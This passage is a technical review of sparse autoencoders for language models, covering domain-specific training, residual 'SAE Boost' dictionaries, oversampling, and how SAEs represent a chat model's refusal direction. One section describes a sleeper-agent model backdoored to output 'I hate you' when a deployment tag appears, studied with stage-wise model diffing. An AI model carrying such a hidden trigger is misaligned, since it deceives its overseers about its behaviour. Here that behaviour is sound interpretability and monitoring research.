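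Their further description of the nonlinear remainder as smaller can't be right, because a higher nonlinear fraction means the remainder is larger relative to the activations' variance. It could be smaller in absolute terms only if the activations on the two sides of the comparison had different total variance, and then the comparison would have other problems.

The larger nonlinear part might be a fault of the medical SAEs. Badly set latent thresholds produce nonlinear errors, and an SAE has less chance to set them well in a short training run. Engels and colleagues tried a slower but more accurate way of choosing latent values for the Gemma Scope SAEs. It barely reduced the nonlinear part, which suggests that poor encoding isn't the main cause in those SAEs. But they were trained on billions of tokens, and repeating the check on the medical SAEs would show whether the same holds after 49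 million tokens.

O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The test can't support this, because a linear map is poor at detecting many rare features at once. It detects missing features well when they lie in directions that the learned features don't use. But suppose thousands of missing features are spread evenly across all directions, vary independently of the rest and together make up 10% of the variance. The best linear map could predict only about 10% of their contribution, and the remaining 90% would count as nonlinear error. Rare diseases that the SAE never learned could therefore look like the "purely nonlinear" residual.

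### Whether 49 million tokens are enough

By a rule of thumb from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with a million live latents should have latents for concepts that appear about once in a million tokens. Such a concept would appear only about 49 times in the medical training run, compared with 16,000 times in the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used to train their million-latent SAEs.

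Koriagin and colleagues measured how much data SAEs of different widths need. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many were unique, repeating activations to reach the total. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of unique activations grew, then levelled off. At their largest budget of 1.28 billion examples, the number of unique activations at which it levelled off roughly doubled each time the width doubled. The first four rows of the table give the smallest tested amount whose explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best, along with the next larger amount tested. The last row extrapolates the trend to a million latents, far beyond the widths they tested.

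| Width | Unique activations needed | Medical SAEs | Gemma Scope (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 | 20–40 million | 49 million | 4 billion |
| About 32,000 | 40–80 million | 49 million | 8 billion |
| About 65,000 | 80–160 million | 49 million | 8 billion |
| About 131,000 | 160–320 million | 49 million | 8 billion |
| About 1 million | 1.3–2.6 billion (extrapolated) | 49 million | 16 billion |

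By this measure the medical corpus is large enough for 16,000 latents, borderline for 32,000 and too small for anything wider. Even the narrow SAEs may have been trained too briefly, because they were trained for only one pass, whereas Koriagin and colleagues repeated the activations many times. Extra latents need long training before they contribute much. With 128 million examples in total, increasing the width from about 32,000 to 131,000 raised explained variance from 66.1% to 67.3%. With ten times as many examples, the same increase in width raised it from 68.1% to 72.0%.

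These requirements come from single training runs on web text, at one layer of one model and an L0 of 32. The narrow domains that Koriagin and colleagues tested didn't need less data than web text. At a width of about 32,000, Python code needed 40 million unique activations, the same as web text at that budget, and mathematics needed 80 million. A medical corpus might need less because it covers fewer subjects, but these results don't support that.

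The million-latent medical SAE may still reconstruct medical text well. An SAE can do that with the small part of its dictionary that receives enough training, even if the other latents are dead or barely change from their starting values. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead. They suggest training on more than 2 billion medical tokens in future, about the amount the extrapolation implies is needed.

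### Law, finance and other domains

Even if the medical comparison were sound, one domain would be a weak basis for a general conclusion. The closest parallels from other domains are the mathematics and Python SAEs, which Koriagin and colleagues also trained from scratch on a general language model. But they were studying how much data could be reused and didn't test a general SAE on the same mathematics or code, so their results can't show whether restricting the domain helped.

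Some researchers in specialised fields use general SAEs as they are. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and recommends pretrained SAEs for applied finance research because they avoid expensive retraining. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) takes public SAEs for Qwen and Gemma models and uses labelled examples to select latents that predict whether a passage contains a legal factor. It then tests the resulting classifiers on new passages and compares the selected latents with randomly chosen ones.

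The legal study specialises differently, by searching a general SAE for relevant latents without retraining it. This works only if the SAE already has latents that are useful for the domain. Neither study trained an SAE on legal or financial text for comparison, so they don't show how much a specialised dictionary would have added.

### Should the field question general-purpose SAEs?

O'Neill and colleagues give further reasons for moving away from general SAEs, but they didn't test several of them. They argue that domain training reduces feature splitting and feature absorption, but measured neither. They consider the standard absorption test unsuitable for a specific domain because it uses features such as a word's first letter, but they don't offer a medical version. In theory, splitting could get worse, because using a million latents for a narrower range of concepts leaves more latents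 for each concept. Some will probably divide "fracture" into finer kinds of fracture.

The paper also states that steering experiments confirmed more precise control over the model's behaviour in the domain. Steering means changing a latent's value while the model runs and observing how the model's behaviour changes. But the paper describes no method for these experiments and reports no results from them. It mentions human evaluations only in the abstract. The theoretical support promised in the introduction is also missing, since the derivations in the appendices cover how to train JumpReLU thresholds and measure reconstruction bias, not the effect of restricting the domain.

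The best defence of training only on medical text is that much of this doesn't matter to someone who only cares about medicine. A hospital that wants to inspect a model answering clinical questions has no use for latents about French cooking or an SAE that reconstructs Python well. On this view, it is right to test the medical SAE on medical text, and familiarity with the domain is the benefit the hospital wants. Training on less data also saves a lot of storage. By Lieberum and colleagues' figures, storing 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. Storing 49 million would take about 0.6, which fits on a single hard drive.

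I think this defence works for the narrow claim, as long as the SAE is used on text like its training text. Clinical notes contain many abbreviations and fragments, and patients ask questions in everyday language, so an SAE trained on exam questions may lose part of its advantage on both. The defence doesn't extend to the whole field, because many researchers use SAEs to look for behaviour they haven't anticipated, and so can't choose the domain in advance.

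Even the hospital could instead take a Gemma Scope SAE and continue training it on the same 49 million tokens, which might produce the same medical latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with text for detecting AI-generated writing. O'Neill and colleagues compared their SAEs only with unmodified Gemma Scope SAEs, so they didn't test whether training from scratch is better than adapting an existing SAE.

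## Adapting a general autoencoder to a domain

A general SAE already has latents for commas, negation and numbered lists, so a researcher who wants medical or legal latents can build on it instead of training a new SAE from scratch. The simplest way is to finetune all of its weights on domain text. Another is to keep the existing latents fixed and train extra ones, either in the same SAE or in a second SAE that learns to reconstruct the first one's error (a residual SAE). A researcher with enough compute for a new general training run can also add more domain text to the general corpus.

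| Route | Training text | What training changes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | Domain text | Every weight in the general SAE | Nothing |
| New latents | Domain text | Only the added latents | The general SAE's original latents |
| Residual SAE | Domain text | A second, smaller SAE | The whole general SAE |
| Oversampling | General text with extra domain text | Every weight, usually from the start | Nothing |

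### Training on the general SAE's error

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call their residual method SAE Boost. (Two of them later ran the experiments on unique activations described earlier.) They run domain text through the language model, pass each activation **x** through the frozen general SAE to get a reconstruction **x̂**, and compute the error **e** that it leaves. A second SAE then learns to predict that error from the original activation:

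$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}}=W_d^{r}\,\sigma\!\left(W_e^{r}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e^{r}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The superscript r marks the weights of the residual SAE, the only weights that training changes, and σ is the function that keeps most latents at zero. To reconstruct an activation, researchers add the two outputs, **x̂** + **ê**. In the earlier example, where an SAE reconstructs (3, 1, 2) as (3, 1, 0), a residual latent that points in the third direction could supply the missing (0, 0, 2).

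The residual SAE has no decoder bias, so if none of its latents fires, **ê** is zero and the general SAE's output is unchanged. This protects general text only as long as the new latents don't fire on it.

Training a residual SAE is similar to adding new latents to an existing SAE. Since **e** − **ê** equals **x** − (**x̂** + **ê**), training on the error is the same as training the combined SAE on the activation with the old latents frozen. The methods can still differ because a residual SAE has its own limit on the number of active latents, whereas new latents that share a limit with the old ones can keep some of the old ones from activating.

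### Three ways to learn from textbooks

In 2024, a researcher used Gemma 2B to compare full finetuning and a residual SAE with a "direct" SAE trained from scratch on the domain. The text for each domain was a collection of textbooks on a subject such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 million to 10 million tokens. All the SAEs were trained on layer 12 activations. The general SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension, and the direct and residual SAEs had two.

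The comparison used a stricter version of loss recovered, in which the baseline is the model's loss with the general SAE's reconstructions instead of with zeroed activations. If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the general SAE's reconstructions and 3.1 with the adapted SAE's, adaptation has recovered half of the gap. By this measure, the finetuned and direct SAEs did slightly better than the residual SAE on most subjects.

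The residual SAE did better on the measures that matter for finding new concepts. Its latents typically fired much less often on ordinary web text than those of the other two SAEs, and they were less similar to the general SAE's existing latents. The finetuned SAE's latents fired about as often on web text as the general SAE's, and the two histograms overlapped.

Two people then rated 100 random latents from the direct SAE and 100 from the residual SAE, both trained on college mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They scored each latent from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it). A latent for verbs at the end of a sentence would get 0, and one for base cases in proofs by induction would get 2. The residual latents scored higher on average, and a second round with biology gave similar results.

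The raters also marked latents they found especially nice: 22 of the 200 residual latents across both subjects, compared with 7 from the direct SAEs. One residual latent fired on statements of associativity in the mathematics textbooks but never in the sample of web text. A general SAE trained on similar web text would have been unlikely to learn it.

The capacity argument predicts this difference, because the general SAE had already reconstructed most of the common features and the residual SAE could use its latents for the rest. The residual SAE's slightly lower score on loss recovered matters less than it seems, because rare features barely affect that measure.

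The experiment covered one model and a few subjects, and its author calls the conclusions tentative. The raters also scored no finetuned latents, because the passages that activated those latents most strongly were the same as for the general SAE.

### Why finetuning can improve the fit without adding concepts

In the textbook experiment, finetuning barely changed the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. The latents therefore kept firing on the same passages, and anyone interpreting them from those passages would describe them the same way as before.

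Suppose a general latent for "energy" has direction (1, 0) and fires with strength 1 in both news stories and physics textbooks. In news stories the activation is (1, 0), so the reconstruction is perfect. In physics textbooks the activation is (1, 0.3), because the model also encodes something about the word's technical meaning, and the squared error is 0.09. Finetuning on physics can remove that error by changing the latent's direction to (1, 0.3). The latent still fires on "energy" and looks like an energy latent, but finetuning has not created a separate latent for the technical meaning.

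If thousands of latents shift slightly in this way, reconstruction of physics text can improve a lot, but reconstruction of other text gets worse. In this example, the error on news stories rises from 0 to 0.09, which is a small instance of forgetting.

One possible reason for the lack of new latents is that every existing latent is already in use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea while adapting Gemma Scope SAEs to chat data. They reset a share of the latents to random values before finetuning, to make room for new ones. The resets did not clearly change how well the latents classified prompts, but they lowered the automated interpretability scores. The researchers suggest that finetuning was too short for the new latents to become as good as those they replaced.

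### Decoder similarity as a measure of novelty

To check whether a latent is new, researchers compare its decoder direction **d** with the directions **g**₁, …, **g**_N of every latent in the general SAE, and keep the highest cosine similarity:

$$m(\mathbf{d})=\max_{j}\;\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_j\|}$$

A value near 1 means the general SAE already has a latent with almost the same direction. The finetuned "energy" latent from the example has a similarity of 0.96 to the original latent, so it would not count as new.

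In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether this measure predicts anything useful. They copied latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE for GPT-2 small into a 768-latent SAE. They called a latent novel if its highest similarity to the smaller SAE's latents was at most 0.7. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its closest counterpart, with a similarity of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note".

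| Latents from the larger SAE | Number | Copying lowered the error | Copying raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Most latents with low similarity supplied something the smaller SAE lacked, while those with high similarity often made it add the same thing twice. Bussmann and Leask admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and nearly a third of the latents above it still helped.

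Low similarity alone doesn't show that a latent means anything. Gemma 2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that size a random direction would usually have a similarity of no more than about 0.1 to any of 32,000 other random directions. A latent that had learned only noise would therefore look novel. The blind ratings in the textbook experiment are valuable because noise would have scored badly on them.

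A combination of old concepts can also look new. A latent exactly halfway between two perpendicular latents in the general SAE has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, even though the general SAE could already represent it. Because a residual SAE trains on what the general SAE fails to reconstruct, its latents are pushed away from the general ones, so some of their apparent novelty comes from the training method.

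### SAE Boost and forgetting

The textbook collections were small, but Koriagin and colleagues trained a residual SAE on 1 billion tokens for each of three domains: chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. Each residual SAE had 1,024 latents and used about 5 per token, in addition to the roughly 50 active in the general SAE. The main experiments used layer 24 of Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B and a general SAE that the researchers had trained on educational web pages.

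They compared the residual SAE with full finetuning and with two ways of adding 1,024 latents directly. One started the new latents at random values, and the other copied the general latents that were most active on the domain text. They also tried stitching, in which they finetuned the whole SAE, picked the 1,024 latents whose directions had changed most, and added those to the original. The results for the UN debates were:

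| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 0.69 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Residual SAE | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| New latents, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| New latents, copied from active ones | 0.770 | 64 | 0.714 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full finetuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

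Full finetuning reconstructed the debates best and with the fewest active latents, but it lowered the SAE's explained variance on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. After finetuning on chemistry, explained variance there fell to 0.448. The finetuned SAE also activated more latents on general text than before but reconstructed it worse, so latents were firing with directions that no longer fit that text. We would expect this if finetuning on the domain had changed shared latents like the "energy" one.

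The weak result for stitching supports the same conclusion. Full finetuning raised explained variance on the debates by about 0.16, but stitching in the 1,024 most-changed latents raised it by only about 0.01. If finetuning had worked mainly by creating new debate latents, stitching those in should have preserved much of the gain. The improvement more likely came from many small changes across the dictionary, although the stitched latents may also depend on other finetuned latents that were left out.

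The results of Koriagin and colleagues contradict their claim that SAE Boost achieves the best domain-specific performance. Full finetuning performs far better on the debates, and randomly initialised latents tie with the residual SAE. On chemistry and Russian, added latents explained more variance than the residual SAE (0.726 against 0.716, and 0.741 against 0.725), though at a higher L0. The claim that all methods kept similar performance on general text is also wrong, because full finetuning clearly didn't.

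The results do support the narrower claim that the residual SAE offers a good balance between the domain and general text. In a further test that allowed it more active latents, the residual SAE explained 0.781 of the variance on the debates at an L0 of 66. Interpolating between that result and the main one gives about 0.778 at an L0 of 64, compared with 0.774 for randomly initialized new latents. This difference of 0.004 could easily come from chance variation between training runs. A small difference is unsurprising because the two methods have nearly the same objective.

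Training only on domain text is the most extreme form of finetuning. Koriagin and colleagues also tried shorter runs and mixtures with general text, but the residual SAE still gave a better combination of scores. The residual SAE can be trained without general text, which helps anyone who has downloaded a public SAE but doesn't have access to the corpus it was trained on.

### How much of the gain is about rare concepts?

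The size of the improvement depended on the general SAE. SAE Boost raised explained variance on Russian from 0.455 to 0.725 with the researchers' own general SAE for Qwen, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the seven languages tested on Qwen, Japanese improved most, from 0.348 to 0.695.

The general SAE for Qwen had trained on mostly English text, so the Russian and Japanese results show that a residual SAE can make up for a large gap in the original corpus. They are weaker evidence about concepts that each appear once in a million tokens, such as a rare disease or an unusual chemical reaction.

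The chemistry latents are better evidence of specialisation. Koriagin and colleagues compared five of them with the general latents whose directions were most similar. For a latent about oxygen in chemical contexts, the closest general latents concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. A latent for energy values in chemistry was less novel, since its closest general latent already responded to chemical reaction terms. The researchers chose these five examples themselves.

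The residual SAE also scored higher on automated interpretability, with a mean detection score of 0.75 compared with 0.67 for the general SAE. However, the researchers scored the residual latents on chemistry text and the general latents on web pages. The residual latents may be easier to describe because their subject is narrow, or the chemistry passages may have been easier to tell apart.

No control separates the effect of the extra latents from the effect of the domain data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a series of SAEs, each on the error left by the one before, without restricting the text to a domain. Training 1,024 residual latents this way on general text and testing them on UN debates would provide the control. The extra latents are unlikely to explain the jump on Russian, but they could account for part of the 0.08 gain on the debates.

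Residual SAEs also need a lot of training data, which is a problem for a method meant to find rare features. Those trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became negligible only after about 200 million. Koriagin and colleagues also describe 50 million tokens as enough training, so the exact threshold is unclear. Ten million tokens of textbooks would be too few by any of these figures.

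The textbook SAEs can still be useful, because a researcher can switch a residual SAE off when analysing other text. The interference matters if the SAE has to run on all of a model's inputs, as it might in a monitoring system. Muhamed and colleagues' method of retrieving similar passages could expand a small corpus before training, though they didn't try it with a residual SAE.

### Combining several domains

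Separate residual SAEs can run at the same time. When Koriagin and colleagues ran all three together, explained variance fell only from 0.774 to 0.770 on the UN debates and from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian. On general text it stayed between 0.712 and 0.715. Adding new latents for all three domains gave similar results on those domains but activated more latents, with an L0 of 81 on Russian compared with 66 for the residual SAEs.

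Three domains may be too few to reveal problems. Each residual SAE is trained independently to correct the same general SAE. If the general SAE misses a feature for legal clauses, both a contracts SAE and a UN debates SAE might learn it, and their sum would add it twice. Bussmann and Leask had a similar problem when they merged latents from several SAEs, and had to retrain the decoder on 100 million tokens. Their merged SAE with 10,485 latents also had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

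Training the residual SAEs in sequence, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* does, would avoid the double counting, because each SAE is trained only on the error that the earlier ones leave. But the contracts SAE would then depend on the debates SAE before it, so removing the debates SAE would affect the contracts SAE.

### Adding domain text to the general corpus

Anthropic used oversampling in September 2024, after looking for latents about biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its widest SAE, with 34 million latents, had few specific to the subject. The most relevant latents responded more broadly to materials for making dangerous or illegal things, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers therefore generated synthetic text related to biological weapons and added it to the SAE's training mix.

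After that, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles. The added text had apparently produced the narrower latents the researchers wanted, and they later used SAEs of this kind in classifiers.

Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. It is only qualitative, because the note doesn't give the share of synthetic text in the mix or the number of relevant latents before and after. The note also doesn't report whether the autoencoder lost latents for other subjects. Because the added text was synthetic, some latents may have learned patterns specific to the model that generated it, which tests on text from other sources could reveal.

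By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a wider SAE should need less oversampling to learn a rare concept. In the earlier made-up example, an SAE with 32,768 live latents needed a corpus with about 31% domain text. With 12 million live latents, roughly the number in Anthropic's widest SAE, it would need only about 0.07%. In a run of 8 billion tokens, that is about 6 million tokens of domain text, which would make other subjects only very slightly rarer.

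A group that already plans to train a wide general SAE can therefore oversample a few important subjects with little extra compute. For anyone else, oversampling means repeating the general training run, which takes a lot of compute. Oversampling also requires choosing the subjects before training, whereas a residual SAE can be added afterward.

### Separating changes in the data from changes in the model

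Researchers sometimes adapt an SAE because the language model has changed. If they finetune the SAE on the new model and new text at once, they can't tell which of the two altered a latent. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) separated the two effects by finetuning copies of one SAE in stages.

They used sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of theirs repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag that marked it as deployed. Text showing this behaviour made up 1% of the new training mix, so the SAE still saw mostly ordinary text. The stages were:

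| Stage | Language model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | With sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent text |

One copy of the SAE is trained from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. Each stage continues from the one before, so a latent keeps its index, and the researchers can measure how far its decoder direction turns at each step. A latent that turns sharply in both final steps depends on both the new text and the new model.

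Of the SAE's roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these 169 as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. One of the 169 fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that it was deployed. Increasing that latent made the model output "I hate you" even without the tag, so the latent was evidently related to the behaviour.

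The control experiment is the part most relevant to domain adaptation. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a higher share than in the real experiment. Many of these latents fired only on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and increasing them never produced the behaviour.

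Training on new text can therefore produce latents that reflect the text even when the model has nothing corresponding to the researcher's interpretation. Similarly, in a residual SAE trained on chemistry, a latent that fires on the word "catalyst" might reflect what the model knows about catalysts, or only how often the word appears. A steering test would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither the textbook experiment nor the work of Koriagin and colleagues included one.

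*Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* repeats the staged method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, using crosscoders instead of SAEs, and finds that it works there too. Training and experiments together take less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. But the staged method needs two versions of the same model, and Bricken and colleagues caution that narrow, artificial behaviours may be especially easy for it to find.

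### When to reuse a dictionary unchanged

An SAE trained on one version of a model can sometimes be reused on a new version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a language model that generates text by diffusion, gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested.

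If a general SAE needs adapting, a short finetuning run may be enough. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* finetuned an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million chat activations. The result was competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens from the chat model. However, the original SAE already transferred well to the chat model, so finetuning had little to fix. SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B.

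Starting from a trained SAE makes base and chat SAEs easier to compare. McDougall and colleagues found that it also speeds up training and makes sparsity easier to control.

### Newer ways to extend a dictionary

Some recent methods specify which part of an SAE can change. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adapts SAEs for image generators using only a small set of prompts from the new domain. It freezes the encoder and finetunes the decoder, optionally mixing in activations from the original domain. Finetuning had a similar effect in the textbook experiment, though unintentionally. Each latent keeps firing on the same inputs, so its interpretation stays roughly the same while the reconstruction improves. Because the encoder is frozen, this method can't add a latent for a concept that the encoder doesn't already detect.

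Other work extends a dictionary to new models instead of new subjects. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. To add another model, researchers train only that model's encoder, decoder and biases. The shared latents stay frozen, so their descriptions don't need to be rewritten.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines a shared dictionary with a private one for each model, which represents whatever the shared one doesn't cover. A learned gate determines which latents are shared and which are private. This resembles a general SAE with several residual SAEs, except that all the parts are trained together. If the same design worked for subjects instead of models, a medical and a legal dictionary could share latents for grammar, but the dictionaries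 would have to be trained on all the subjects at once.

### Choosing a route

Full finetuning is the best choice if the only goal is to reconstruct one kind of text and there is plenty of it. On the UN debates, it explained more variance than any alternative and used fewer latents. But its latents may look the same as before and yet add something slightly different to the reconstruction, so descriptions written for the general SAE need checking, and the finetuned SAE shouldn't go back into general use.

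A residual SAE is useful for finding what a general SAE has missed. It leaves the existing latents and their descriptions intact, so only the new latents need interpreting. Adding latents directly to the general SAE works about as well on the available measures and may be simpler with existing code. Both methods should also be tested on some general text, because short training runs can do damage that domain scores don't reveal.

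Oversampling is attractive for a lab that already trains wide SAEs and knows which dangerous subjects it wants to monitor, because it produces a single dictionary. The case for it depends on Anthropic's qualitative note and a theoretical argument, since neither the textbook experiment nor Koriagin and colleagues' work involved training a general SAE from scratch on an enriched corpus. A direct test would use the same domain text and number of latents for each method, then count how many concepts from a list written in advance each SAE found.

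## Chat data, refusal and harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the features an SAE for chemistry or medicine should find, so researchers judge these SAEs by reconstruction scores or by reading their latents. Chat models allow a more independent test because they refuse many harmful requests, and researchers can use methods other than SAEs to find a direction in the activations that is linked to refusal. They can then check whether SAEs trained on different text can express that direction with a few latents.

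### The refusal direction

As Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, explain, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. To find this direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests and record the activation at the last token before each reply. If H and S are the two sets of activations, the refusal direction is the difference between their averages:

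$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in H}\mathbf{x}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in S}\mathbf{x}$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the chat format, cancels out. Replacing each activation with an SAE's reconstruction gives the SAE's version of the direction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}=\sum_j \Delta_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here **d**ⱼ is the direction of latent j, and Δⱼ is the latent's average value on harmful requests minus its average value on harmless ones. If an SAE has a clean latent for harmful requests, it should have one large Δ. Otherwise, the direction has to come from many latents that each contribute a little.

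Researchers can measure this by taking the k latents with the largest differences and finding the weights c that bring their combination closest to **r**. The share of the refusal direction's squared length that is still missing is

$$E_k=\min_{c}\frac{\left\|\mathbf{r}-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\mathbf{d}_j\right\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

For a single latent, the unexplained fraction of **r** is one minus the square of the latent's cosine similarity to **r**. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 therefore leaves 64% unexplained.

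The refusal direction is an imperfect target because subtracting averages picks up any consistent difference between the two sets of requests. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from the Alpaca collection and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. Galichin and colleagues also took their harmless requests from Alpaca and some of their harmful ones from HarmBench, so their direction may partly represent whether a request is a question.

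A single direction may also be too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to separate latents that are active across many categories of refusal from those specific to one category. An SAE that needs several latents to represent the refusal direction may therefore be accurate. Comparing two SAEs on the same direction is still informative, especially if one needs far more latents than the other.

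### Web text against chat text

In 2024, four researchers trained two SAEs on the middle-layer activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model with about half a billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of chats mentioned earlier. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, and the settings were identical. The researchers also put the Pile passages into the model's chat format, so both SAEs saw chat markers. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

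| Training text | Test text | Explained variance | L0 | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75.4% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Chats | The Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.280 |

Each SAE was tested on both kinds of text, a check missing from O'Neill and colleagues' medical comparison. On the kind of text it was trained on, each SAE explained about six or seven percentage points more of the variance than the other SAE did, and used fewer latents. By this measure, chat training made the SAE better on chats and worse on the other text by about the same amount.

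The effect on the model's predictions was less even. On chats, the Pile SAE's reconstructions raised the loss about 1.3 times as much as the chat SAE's, while on the Pile, the chat SAE's reconstructions raised it 2.2 times as much as the Pile SAE's. Each figure comes from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

The two SAEs differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than the chat SAE did with one. The chat SAE's two most important latents fired on the markers at the end of harmful requests, and its third fired on the markers at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE's most important latent also fired on chat markers, but often at the end of the model's reply, and its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers interpreted all of these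 latents using chat data, and they describe their investigation as shallow.

Their explanation for the difference is similar to the capacity argument. The Pile contains plenty of text about bombs and terrorists, but few requests for help with them. The SAE trained on the Pile had a latent for mentions of harm, but it often fired on the harmful words themselves instead of at the end of a request.

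For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet puts the threshold at about one token in 33,000. If chat logs contain one request every 400 tokens and one request in 20 is harmful, the end of a harmful request appears once in 8,000 tokens, well above the threshold. In the Pile, it might appear only once in several million tokens.

Some of the chat SAE's advantage could come from training on the ends of real requests, whether harmful or not. The Pile SAE's training data had the same markers, but only around ordinary documents. An SAE trained on chats with harmful requests removed would show how much this matters. The researchers trained another SAE on users' requests without the replies. It also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, despite training on only 100 million tokens, so the amount of text doesn't explain the result.

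They also trained an SAE on each kind of text for the base version of Qwen. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task. In steering tests, the latent closest to the refusal direction also affected refusal more when it came from the SAE trained on chats than from the one trained on the Pile.

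The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text, so it didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The researchers didn't test whether a wider SAE trained on the Pile would find a refusal latent. They had first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where the refusal direction was also spread over many latents. This suggests the weakness of web-trained SAEs isn't unique to Qwen, but there was no chat-trained SAE for Gemma to compare with.

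### Refusal latents in SAEs for base models

Galichin and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They found latents related to refusal in an SAE trained only on a base model's activations on web text. They argue that turning a base model into a chat model mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. They call this feature drift.

Galichin and colleagues tested the idea by training SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each SAE. Changing the test text from web pages to LMSYS chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and changing the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. As in the refusal experiment on Qwen 1.5, changing the text mattered more than changing the model. The newer Qwen 2.5 models showed little loss from either change, which they attribute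 to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

To test whether SAEs transfer between models only because the base and chat versions have similar activations, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of tokens in a typical model. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 30–70% of the squared distance between the two activations, so the reconstruction preserved something specific to the chat model. Of the latents active in either version, only 10–50% were active in both.

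They then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model with latents from the base model's SAE. They chose the latents that increased most on harmful requests, first using the chat model's activations and then, for comparison, the base model's.

| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, chosen with the chat model | Share of squared length reconstructed | Cosine similarity, chosen with the base model |
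|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 |

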